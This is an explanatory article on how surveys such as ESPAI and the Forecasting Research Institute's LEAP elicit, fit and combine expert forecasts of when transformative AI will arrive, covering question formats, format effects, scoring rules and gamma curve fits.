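# How to elicit and combine expert forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

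## What an arrival forecast contains and how surveys collect one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the world on a civilisational scale. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. Policymakers still have to act on some guess, even if they never write it down, as the research group AI Impacts points out in the *FAQ* on its survey methods.

A common way to get an explicit estimate is to survey people who know the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. It also gives the usual warning that AI researchers know the technology and its history but may have no special skill at forecasting and no special knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Such surveys rarely use the phrase "transformative AI". They ask about more specific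 milestones, and a forecast date means little without the milestone it refers to.

### Why the answer is a distribution

A full forecast of when transformative AI will arrive is an arrival distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over all the possible dates and the possibility that it never arrives. A single year leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is. Two people might both answer 2050, though one would be astonished by any date outside 2045 to 2055 and the other thinks 2032 and 2095 are both quite possible. The difference matters to anyone planning for the early 2030s, because only the second person considers arrival then quite possible.

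In April and May 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The milestone was a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave dates, assuming this happens. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 80%. The median answers for the date, if it happens, were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

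Each of those four numbers is a separate median across experts, so there may be no expert who holds all of them. If a forecaster did, her dates would assume arrival before 2100, which she considers only 80% likely, so each conditional probability must be multiplied by 0.8 to give an unconditional probability.

| By | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Probability overall | Added per year since the row above |
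| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.5 points (from 2026) |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 1.8 points |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 1.3 points |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 0.6 points |

The third column gives four points on her cumulative curve, or CDF, which shows the probability that arrival has happened by each date. The curve starts near zero today and cannot fall. Her curve passes 20% in 2039 and 60% in 2065, and is at 80% at the end of the century.

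The last column shows roughly her density, which is the slope of the cumulative curve, or how much probability each year receives. The density peaks in the 2040s and then thins into a long right tail. The area under the density curve between any two dates is the probability of arrival between them.

A quantile is the date at which the cumulative curve reaches a given probability. Her 20% quantile is 2039 and her 60% quantile is 2065. The 50% quantile is the median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. It falls between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those points puts it at about 2057. The Institute's heading gives 2050, seven years earlier, but leaves out the condition "if it happens before 2100". Both years are correct, since 2050 is her median under that condition and 2057 is her median without it.

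Her forecast is also skewed, or lopsided. She gives a 50% chance to arrival in the 31 years between 2026 and 2057, 30% to the 43 years after that, and 20% to arrival after 2100 or never. Most arrival forecasts are skewed this way because the event can't happen earlier than today but can happen arbitrarily late.

Those last 20 points are her chance of non-arrival, which covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival ever. The survey question doesn't separate the two. If somebody asks her for the date by which she is 90% sure of arrival, she can't name one before 2100, because her curve reaches only 80% by then.

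Let *T* be the arrival date. The cumulative curve is *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), the density is the slope of *F*, and the quantile for a probability *p* is the first date *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches *p*. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived by a survey's last date *h* is 1 − *F*(*h*). If *G* is the cumulative curve assuming arrival before 2100, the forecaster above has *F*(*t*) = 0.8 × *G*(*t*) for dates up to 2100.

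### Three choices

Respondents to the two main expert surveys, described below, give only a few numbers, and the analyst estimates a whole curve of this kind from them. Getting from the experts' beliefs to a headline such as "50% by 2047" involves three choices.

Collecting and using arrival forecasts involves three choices. The first is what to ask. A respondent can give a single year, the dates for some set probabilities, the probabilities for some set dates, or a drawing of the full distribution. The second is how to summarise each person's answer, which can include fitting a smooth curve through three points and reducing a skewed curve to one year. The third is how to combine the answers of people who disagree. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes the last two in practice. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to each response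 and then aggregates the distributions, and both steps take judgement.

Disagreement isn't a minor complication here. A combined curve that stretches from 2030 to 2100 could come from a thousand people who are each unsure over the whole range. It could also come from a thousand confident people who contradict one another. In the first three rounds of the Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the total variation in forecasts into these two parts, across every question that let people express uncertainty. The experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of it and disagreement between experts for 51%. (Those questions concern many aspects of AI, so the split for arrival dates alone may differ.)

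### The two main surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI, is the larger of the two. AI Impacts has run it since 2016, and its population is everyone who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors from five conferences and one journal, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid drawing in people with strong views about AI risk. The organisers also paid respondents.

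To keep the survey short, each person saw a random selection of the questions. Each of 39 fairly narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, received date estimates from about 250 people. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 1,714 people gave dates. Another 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

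For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half answered fixed-probabilities questions, which asked in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered fixed-years questions, usually about the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave markedly later dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three pairs. Averaging the fitted cumulative curves across people gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For FAOL, which looks nearly equivalent to HLMI, the same procedure gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, almost seventy years after the 50% date for HLMI.

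The HLMI question handles non-arrival differently from the AGI question above. Its forecasts are fitted with a gamma curve, which always rises toward 100%, so the fit can put arrival very far off but cannot represent "never". The question also told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, which rules out war or collapse as reasons for non-arrival. The 2047 figure is therefore also conditional, but on a different assumption from the Institute's 2050.

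The shaded band that Grace and colleagues draw around their combined curve shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view. It narrowed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds because the sample grew from 738 people to 2,778, but individual researchers still disagreed as much as before. The range of dates between a 25% and a 75% chance is a different quantity. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that it combines the uncertainty participants expressed.

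AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of a newer round, the 2024 survey. Its full title ends "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates have moved earlier again. The 2023 round is still especially useful for questions of method because it has both a journal paper and a public reanalysis with open-source code.

For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute picked its experts, choosing highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. It has surveyed them regularly since June 2025, and the first three waves had 339 experts. The Institute also surveys members of the public and a group of "superforecasters", people who were outstandingly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, most of which concerned geopolitics.

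LEAP panelists usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the quantity they forecast need not be a date. For the share of US work hours that will involve help from generative AI in 2030, the median expert gave 18% as the 50% quantile and 9% as the 25% quantile. The 25% quantile means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Murphy and colleagues normally report the median across experts at each quantile, whereas Grace and colleagues, whose survey asks different questions, average the experts' whole curves.

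ESPAI reaches a broad population that the organisers did not handpick, but respondents spend only about 15 minutes on dozens of unfamiliar questions. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote out their reasons, and its repeated waves let readers see how the same people change their minds. However, LEAP's results depend more on whom the Institute chose to invite.

### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

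Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If she is calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen. When she forecasts dates or quantities, the true value should fall between her 25% and 75% quantiles about half the time.

A good forecast needs to be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, or a narrow range of dates. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts aren't sharp enough to help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasts that are sharp but not calibrated are overconfident.

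A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her penalty will be 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Her expected penalty rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%, or to 0.25 if she hedges and says 50%. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

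Some sensible-looking rules reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Arrival forecasts can rarely go through this test in time to be useful. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 may have to wait until 2039 for a score, and even then the score carries little information. If 2039 ends without AGI, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a rival's 10% forecast gets 0.01, where lower is better. The rival scores better, but even if 20% was exactly right, this outcome would occur four times in five. Adding more dates doesn't help much, because forecasts for 2030, 2040 and 2050 all depend on the same single arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and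 Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Forecasts on short-range questions can be checked, and the early results suggest that most groups underestimated AI progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert in LEAP expected the best AI system to reach 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed, though the problem set changes over time and later scores could be lower. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with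 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

This is decent evidence that experts' short-range forecasts have recently underestimated the pace of progress, but weaker evidence about their arrival dates. All the milestones fall within one period of fast progress, so they amount to fewer independent tests than their number suggests. An expert can also misjudge next year's benchmark score and still be right about how far such scores are from machines that can do every job.

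## Asking for a year, for quantiles or for probabilities by a date

Most respondents do not have a settled probability distribution for the arrival date. They have to work out an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question can move that answer by decades. If they did have a settled distribution, the choice of question would hardly matter, because each format would pick out points on the same curve.

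Take the forecaster from the previous section, whose cumulative curve reaches 20% in 2039, 40% in 2050, 60% in 2065 and 80% in 2100. If she answered in 2026 with perfect consistency, the four main formats would get the following from her. (The figures assume straight lines between those points.)

| Format | Her answer | What the analyst can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single year | 2057 | How unsure she is, and that she gives 20% to no arrival by 2100 |
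| Fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) | 2033, 2057, no date this century | How high her probability gets by 2100, except that it is between 50% and 90% |
| Fixed years (10, 20 and 50 years ahead) | 15%, 33%, 66% | When she reaches 50%, except that it is between 2046 and 2076 |
| Full distribution (20 chips) | Four chips each on 2026–2039, 2040–2050, 2051–2065, 2066–2100 and "later or never" | Any probability smaller than 5% |

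### The case for each format

A single year is quick to give and easy to remember, and most people repeat forecasts in that form. Asking only for a year may also bring more replies, though the gain may be small. Grace and colleagues report that in ESPAI's 2023 round, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Of those who saw the most-skipped question, which asked for three dates, 90% still answered.

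When asked for a year, some respondents give the date they find most likely and others give the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Conditions are also easily lost when a forecast is reduced to a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI progress, in 2027 in their headline. But their actual forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They think this will likely arrive at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress down by much. For similar reasons, Adamczewski advises against one-year summaries and recommends giving at least two points on the curve.

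Fixed-probabilities questions suit milestones whose timing is very uncertain, because the respondent chooses the dates. The same question works for a milestone that may be five years away, such as folding laundry, or five hundred, such as automating the last human job. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used this format to ask about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The means were later, at 2036, 2081 and 2183, because a few answers many centuries away are enough to raise a mean. A mean also cannot include the "never" answers.

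This format handles non-arrival badly. Someone who ticks "never" when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90% might think arrival 85% likely or only 51% likely. Without a "never" box, hardly anyone raises the possibility. ESPAI respondents typed their answers into a blank field, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues coded answers such as "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years. About 875 people gave dates for HLMI (machines better and cheaper than workers at every task). In Adamczewski's tables, their mean date for a 90% chance is 457,000 years away, which is almost exactly what four answers of 100 million years would produce. So only about four people seem to have said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%. The median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive before 2100. The milestones differ, and "not before 2100" is a weaker claim than "never", but it is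 hard to believe that so few AI researchers have serious doubts.

Fixed-years questions let experts who think a milestone may never happen say so, for example by giving it a 30% chance by 2100, without having to name a year for it. Because the answers lie between 0% and 100%, one extreme answer can't distort the average as much as a very distant year can when years are averaged. Planners can also ask about the date that matters to them, such as 2035, and calculate a Brier score when it arrives.

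Asking for probabilities by a date requires guessing in advance which dates will be informative. For FAOL, the automation of all occupations, ESPAI's dates were too early. The median chance within 50 years was only 10%, and at least 15% of respondents put it at zero, so an analyst can't tell when those people expect it. For the single occupation of retail salesperson, the last date was too late to be informative about many respondents, since more than a quarter gave 100% by 2073. ESPAI's dates also count from the day of the survey, so "within 10 years" meant 2026 in the first round and 2033 in the 2023 round. Adamczewski notes that comparing rounds therefore requires a fitted curve.

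Letting experts draw the whole distribution closes most of these gaps. In SHELF, a protocol from Sheffield for eliciting expert judgement, experts can place chips, each worth an equal share of probability, in bins that represent ranges of dates. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, users shape a curve with sliders and can leave some probability beyond the end of the range. Both methods let experts see their distribution and correct it. ESPAI's respondents couldn't do this because they only typed numbers and never saw the curve that the analysts fitted to their answers.

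Drawing a distribution takes longer, though, and somebody still has to choose the bins. With 20 chips, an expert can't give a bin a nonzero probability below 5%, and sliders can only make the shapes the software allows. Drawing would be hard to fit into a survey as quick as ESPAI, but it suits a small panel with someone on hand to explain the tool.

### ESPAI's experiment

ESPAI provides the best evidence on how much the format matters, because the organisers assigned the two question types at random, and each person kept the same type throughout. For HLMI in 2023 the two groups had 875 and 837 people. These are the median answers in Adamczewski's tables:

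| Milestone | Years until a given probability | Probability within a given number of years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 10%: 5 years; 50%: 20 years; 90%: 50 years | 10 years: 10%; 20 years: 30%; 40 years: 50% |
| FAOL | 10%: 40 years; 50%: 70 years; 90%: 100 years | 10 years: 0%; 20 years: 2%; 50 years: 10% |

(The last date for HLMI is 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier round, which the organisers kept for consistency.)

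When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), people typically answered 20, but those asked for the probability of HLMI by given dates typically didn't reach 50% until 40 years out.

These answers ought to match. Someone's 50% date is at most 20 years away exactly when she thinks there is at least a 50% chance within 20 years, or *F*(20) ≥ 0.5 in the notation of the previous section. At least half of the first group gave 20 years or less, so about half of the second group should have given 50% or more for 20 years, and the median there should have been at least about 50%. The actual median was 30%. The organisers assigned people at random, so the groups should differ only by chance, and with more than 800 people in each, chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large.

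For FAOL, one group put a 50% chance at 70 years, and the other gave a 10% chance of it happening within 50 years. One person could believe both, so the fair comparison is at 10%, where the first group gave 40 years and the second 50. The gap runs in the same direction as for HLMI but is much smaller in proportion.

Grace and colleagues find the same doubling for HLMI when they average the fitted curves within each format. The combined curve reaches 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years for the fixed-years group. The headline forecast of 24 years, or 2047, combines the two formats, so a different mix of them would have changed it.

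The effect also appears for narrower milestones, though not for all of them. Half the people asked about retail salespeople in 2043 gave a 50% chance or less, but only about 15% of those asked for the date of a 50% chance named 2043 or later. Levermore (2023), who scored some of the forecasts from the 2016 round, also compared the formats on ten narrow tasks for which both had produced an answer about the same ten-year horizon. The fixed-years answer was later for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two.

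The format effect matters less for trends. Even the fixed-years group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign of a substantial shift towards earlier dates. If the organisers keep the mix of formats constant, readers can trust the change between rounds more than the level in any one round.

### Why the formats disagree

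Nobody has shown what causes the gap. The most natural explanation is anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust it too little. A respondent asked for a 50% date may start from the present and stop too early, at the first date when arrival seems plausible. A respondent asked about the next 20 years may start from a low probability, since no such machine exists yet, and raise it too little. Both errors would make the first format imply earlier arrival than the second, as ESPAI found.

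The numbers in the question may also anchor the answers. A list of 10%, 50% and 90% suggests that the event will eventually be almost certain, and a list of dates that ends at 50 years may suggest that 50 years is a long time. The ESPAI data can't show whether this anchoring occurs, because everyone who was asked about the same milestone in the same format saw the same numbers.

Respondents do round their answers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, AI researchers and members of the public guessed how each group would answer. Some guessed a probability for a set date and others a date for a set probability. Three of the four median guesses about probabilities were exactly 50%, and almost all the quartiles of the guesses about dates were years ending in zero. But rounding can't explain a gap as wide as the one for HLMI, since people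 don't round 50% down to 30%. It probably matters more near the bottom of the scale, where 0% can mean any small probability.

Some respondents may also misread the fixed-years question. Someone who takes the three blanks as separate periods might write 10%, 30% and 60%, meaning 10% in the first decade, another 30% in the second and the rest after that. An analyst who reads these as cumulative probabilities will place her forecast much later than she intended. Grace and colleagues looked for this mistake and discarded 117 answers that added up to 100%, but only from people who had also given falling probabilities to another question, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. They would have kept a rising set like the one above if the respondent's other answers never fell. It is unclear how common such answers are, but the anonymised data are public, so anyone could count them.

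Doubts about whether a milestone will ever happen could add to the gap, because only the fixed-years format lets respondents express them easily. But these doubts should mainly affect the answers at 90%, and for HLMI the formats already disagree at 10%, with 5 years in one and 10 in the other. A test would be more reliable than my guess, and it would be easy to run. Researchers could vary the dates and probabilities they offer and see whether the answers change with them.

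### Whether one format is more accurate

In early 2023 Levermore checked the 2016 survey's short-range forecasts, using the experts' median answers for 32 narrow tasks. Levermore judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been worse if the experts had put every date 1.5 times further away (0.27) or closer by the same factor (0.29).

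The experts therefore got the overall pace about right, but their score is less impressive than it looks. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. The experts did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since one random reshuffling of their dates among the tasks scored 0.31. Levermore also rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability in the question, which probably made the experts' score slightly worse.

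The main limitation for choosing a format is that Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The earliest fixed-years answers were for ten years ahead, so they could not be scored until 2026. The two formats can now be compared directly. For an AI-composed song good enough for the US top 40, for example, people asked when the probability would reach 50% answered 10 years, and people asked for the probability within 10 years answered 27.5%. Scoring every such pair would test the two formats on the same tasks and the same population.

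The evidence so far is indirect, and it leans towards fixed probabilities. Todd found that AI experts have recently expected slower progress than occurred. The fixed-years format usually produces later dates, so it would presumably have done worse. This support is weak because a format that produces earlier dates will look accurate when progress is fast and inaccurate when it stalls, and neither result would reveal much about forecasts 40 years out.

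*Exploring Metaculus’s AI Track Record* covers 88 resolved AI questions on which users had forecast a continuous quantity by giving a full distribution, with 13,683 predictions from 1,114 people. The platform's combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. But Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and no comparable group answered the same questions in another format, so it is impossible to tell how much entering full distributions with sliders improved the forecasts.

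### Percentages and odds

How people write a probability can also matter, at least for small probabilities. In a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who wrote a percentage. Others saw the odds of some rare events and then filled in "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. Both figures appear in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The respondents were college graduates, whom Grace and colleagues describe as lay people, so AI researchers' answers might not shift as much.

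The second version changed both the notation and the examples. One example was the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. A respondent who has just read that may decide that extinction must be even less likely, which would be anchoring again and have little to do with the use of odds.

AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines the percentages in its own survey. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. The effect had also turned up only once, and the answers people give after reading about lightning aren't necessarily better. These are good arguments about the 5% figure, but they are less reassuring about answers of 0% and 1%, which may mean anything from "unlikely" to "practically impossible". Arrival surveys collect such answers mostly for the next few years and for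 demanding milestones. For example, the median respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, and a planner might want to know whether that meant one in 300 or one in a million.

### Forecasting a vote instead of an event

LEAP had a different wording problem. One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute first presented this predicted share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

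The share of votes a panelist predicts for a scenario can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, so she predicts a share of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 23%. Another panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of his colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Both write 23%, although one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it none. Some panelists may also have skimmed the question and written their own probability of rapid progress, which makes the average even harder to interpret.

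After critics on the Forum pointed this out, the Institute corrected the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

A co-author of the report, who was not speaking for the Institute, defended the question. They argued that no measurement will settle which scenario came true, so the panel's later verdict gives the Institute something to score forecasts against and base rewards on. That is a fair reason to ask panelists to predict the vote, but not to leave out the direct question, since a survey can include both. LEAP's AGI question avoids the worst of the problem by asking panelists for the probability that most of the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no event.

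*A major flaw* also objects to the scenarios because even the slow one includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Because the list has no lower option, respondents may treat that as the least that could happen. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Neither side can show how much the list influenced the answers without a second version of the question that starts from a lower scenario.

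### A set of questions

The evidence above supports using more than one format, assigning them at random and asking about non-arrival separately. For a large survey, that could look like this:

1. Everyone reads the milestone and any conditions, and then answers two questions: "What is the probability that this happens before 2100?" and "What is the probability that it never happens?"
2. A random half give the dates by which their overall probability reaches 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Next to each blank is a box that reads "My probability never gets this high."
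3. The other half give the total probability of arrival between now and the end of each of several calendar years. Half of them see 2030, 2035 and 2050, and the rest see 2050, 2070 and 2090.
4. Everyone sees a plot of their answers and may revise them. The analysts keep both versions.
5. Everyone answers a few short-range questions in the same format, with outcomes due within two years.
6. Anyone who gives a probability of 1% or less gets a follow-up: "Is that closer to 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or less?"

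The non-arrival questions come first so that people know their own upper limit on the probability of arrival before they start naming dates. LEAP's AGI question starts in a similar way but then asks for dates assuming AGI arrives, whereas all the probabilities here are unconditional, so no one has to convert them. In the third step, 2050 appears in both lists. If people who see it last give a different probability from people who see it first, the listed dates are acting as anchors, and analysts can measure the size of the effect. Calendar years also let analysts compare successive rounds directly.

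The fourth step should catch many of the people who mistake cumulative probabilities for shares, and their first answers can still be used to compare formats. The short-range questions could show, within a couple of years, which format produces better forecasts from the same kind of people. The options in the follow-up on small probabilities may also act as anchors, so the organisers could give some respondents a blank "1 in X" instead.

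A survey as large as ESPAI would still have several hundred respondents for each version, and the organisers could publish the results by format before combining them. A panel of a few dozen people is too small to split this way, so its members would do better to draw their full distributions, with one bin for "after 2100" and another for "never".

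## Building a full curve from a few answers

ESPAI's forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 comes from averaging more than 1,700 curves. Each respondent gave three numbers, and the analysts chose a curve to fit them.

### Why analysts fit curves

ESPAI needs curves to combine its two question formats, because an analyst can't average "20 years" with "30%". Once both answers are curves, the analyst can read a probability off each for any date.

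Curves also let analysts compare surveys that asked about different dates. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and asked some of them about the next 10, 20 and 50 years (2029, 2039 and 2069). ESPAI's 2023 round asked about HLMI by 2033, 2043 and 2063, so the two surveys have no date in common. The research group Epoch AI had the same problem when it compared published timelines, because not every source gave a probability for each year.

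Zhang and colleagues also argue that a full curve lets an analyst give a forecaster credit for a near miss, because it has a probability for every date. Suppose a forecaster gives a high probability that an event will happen by 7 July, and it happens on 14 July. If she is scored only on the 7 July question, she does badly, though most people would say she was nearly right.

But a curve adds assumptions that the respondent never made. Adamczewski accepts that for one milestone in one format, it may be better to report the raw answers, because respondents actually gave those numbers.

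Raw answers also limit what the probabilities can be for the dates in between. Someone who gives 10% by 2033 and 50% by 2043 must give between 10% and 50% by 2038. An analyst could report that range without fitting a curve. The range is accurate but often too wide to be useful, and for dates after the last answer it extends to 100%. It makes sense to publish the raw answers for the dates people were asked about and use the curve only for comparisons that need one.

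### ESPAI's gamma fits

The method goes back to the first ESPAI paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and later rounds kept it. The analyst assumes that each person's arrival distribution is a gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*.

Here *t* is the number of years from the survey, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The scale *θ* stretches the curve, so doubling it doubles the number of years until each date. The shape *k* sets the ratios between those numbers of years.

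Someone who gives the median answers for FAOL puts the chance at 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70 and 90% within 100. A computer tries different pairs of values for *k* and *θ*. For each pair, it calculates the curve's probabilities at 40, 70 and 100 years and adds up the squared differences from 10%, 50% and 90%. It keeps the pair with the smallest total.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three answers exactly. The ratio of the 50% date to the 10% date, here 70/40, determines *k*. The 50% date then determines *θ*, leaving nothing to adjust for the 90% date. A gamma curve through this person's first two answers reaches 90% after about 112 years, but she said 100. They differ because her dates are evenly spaced and a gamma curve is always skewed to the right. Least squares spreads the error across all three answers and gives probabilities of about 8%,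 52% and 88% at her dates, which is close enough for most purposes.

Fitting a curve distorts some answers much more. In one of Adamczewski's examples from the 2023 data, a respondent put the chance of arrival within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The fit had reduced the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

Adamczewski noticed that when the gamma curve fits poorly, it tends to match two answers well and miss the third, and in the worst cases the missed answer is always the 10% or the 90% one. This happens because the fit minimizes the sum of squared errors. If the curve reaches nearly 100% at the date where the answer was 90%, that adds only about 0.1², or 0.01, to the total, and no overshoot at that date can add more. The same limit applies if the curve falls to zero where the answer was 10%. A miss at the 50% answer can add up to 0.25, so minimizing the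 total favors a miss at one of the ends.

### Other losses and other curves

Adamczewski's preferred measure of error is the log loss,

−Σ [*p* log *p̂* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p̂*)],

where *p* is the stated probability and *p̂* is the curve's probability at the same date. Under squared error, turning 90% into 99.98% costs about as much as turning 50% into 60%. Under log loss it costs more than 25 times as much, counting from the lowest loss possible at each point. The curve therefore can't treat an end point as expendable, and the extreme distortions go away, although a gamma curve still misses some answers.

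To match all three answers, Adamczewski used "flexible" curves based on interpolation, which pass exactly through any number of points and stay smooth in between. The algorithm is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public, so others can check the results. Joining the points with straight lines would also match the answers, but the curve would have corners where the lines meet. Adding a parameter to a standard family of distributions may not be enough. Adamczewski also tried the generalised gamma distribution, which has three parameters, but it apparently can't match every set of three answers either.

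Adamczewski changed the loss function, then the distribution family, then both, and the average curve barely moved. The headline dates in the reanalysis differ a good deal from ESPAI's, but that is because Adamczewski took medians across people and merged HLMI with FAOL. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits to not fully understanding why the bad ones had so little effect.

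ESPAI averages respondents' probabilities, which is probably part of the reason that poorly fitted individual curves have little effect on the combined forecast. Adamczewski informally estimates that minimizing squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. If 15% of the curves were ten percentage points too high at the same date and the rest were accurate, the average at that date would be 1.5 points too high. The actual error at any one date should be smaller, because respondents' dates are scattered over decades. Changing one respondent's probability from 90% to 99.98% also barely changes an average of probabilities, though it would change an average of odds much more.

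The choice of loss depends on what the curves are for. Squared error is good enough for ESPAI's average, but log loss or an interpolated curve is better for studying individual researchers or combining their forecasts on the odds scale. Since interpolated curves take little extra work and preserve people's answers, there isn't much reason to keep using the gamma fits, even for the average.

### Beyond the last answer

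For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues also fit curves, but to 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They use a gamma curve for quantities with a limit on one side only, such as dollars invested, and a beta curve for quantities with limits on both sides, such as percentages. They measure errors in the units of the forecast, whereas ESPAI measures them in probabilities. For a question about dates, they would minimise the squared errors in years. ESPAI could hardly do this with its own data, because the huge number it substitutes for "never" would outweigh the other answers.

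Murphy and colleagues warn that their curves may be less reliable below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, where they had no answers to fit and where half of each person's probability lies. They therefore publish raw figures next to the fitted ones. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the middle half of the pooled curve runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, while the middle half of the experts' own 50% quantiles runs from 9% to 30%. The pooled range is wider mainly because it includes each expert's uncertainty as well as the differences between experts. The near-even split between those two sources of variation, reported earlier, also comes from the fitted curves. It depends on the tails more than the quartiles do, because it is a split of variance, which gives outlying values a lot of weight.

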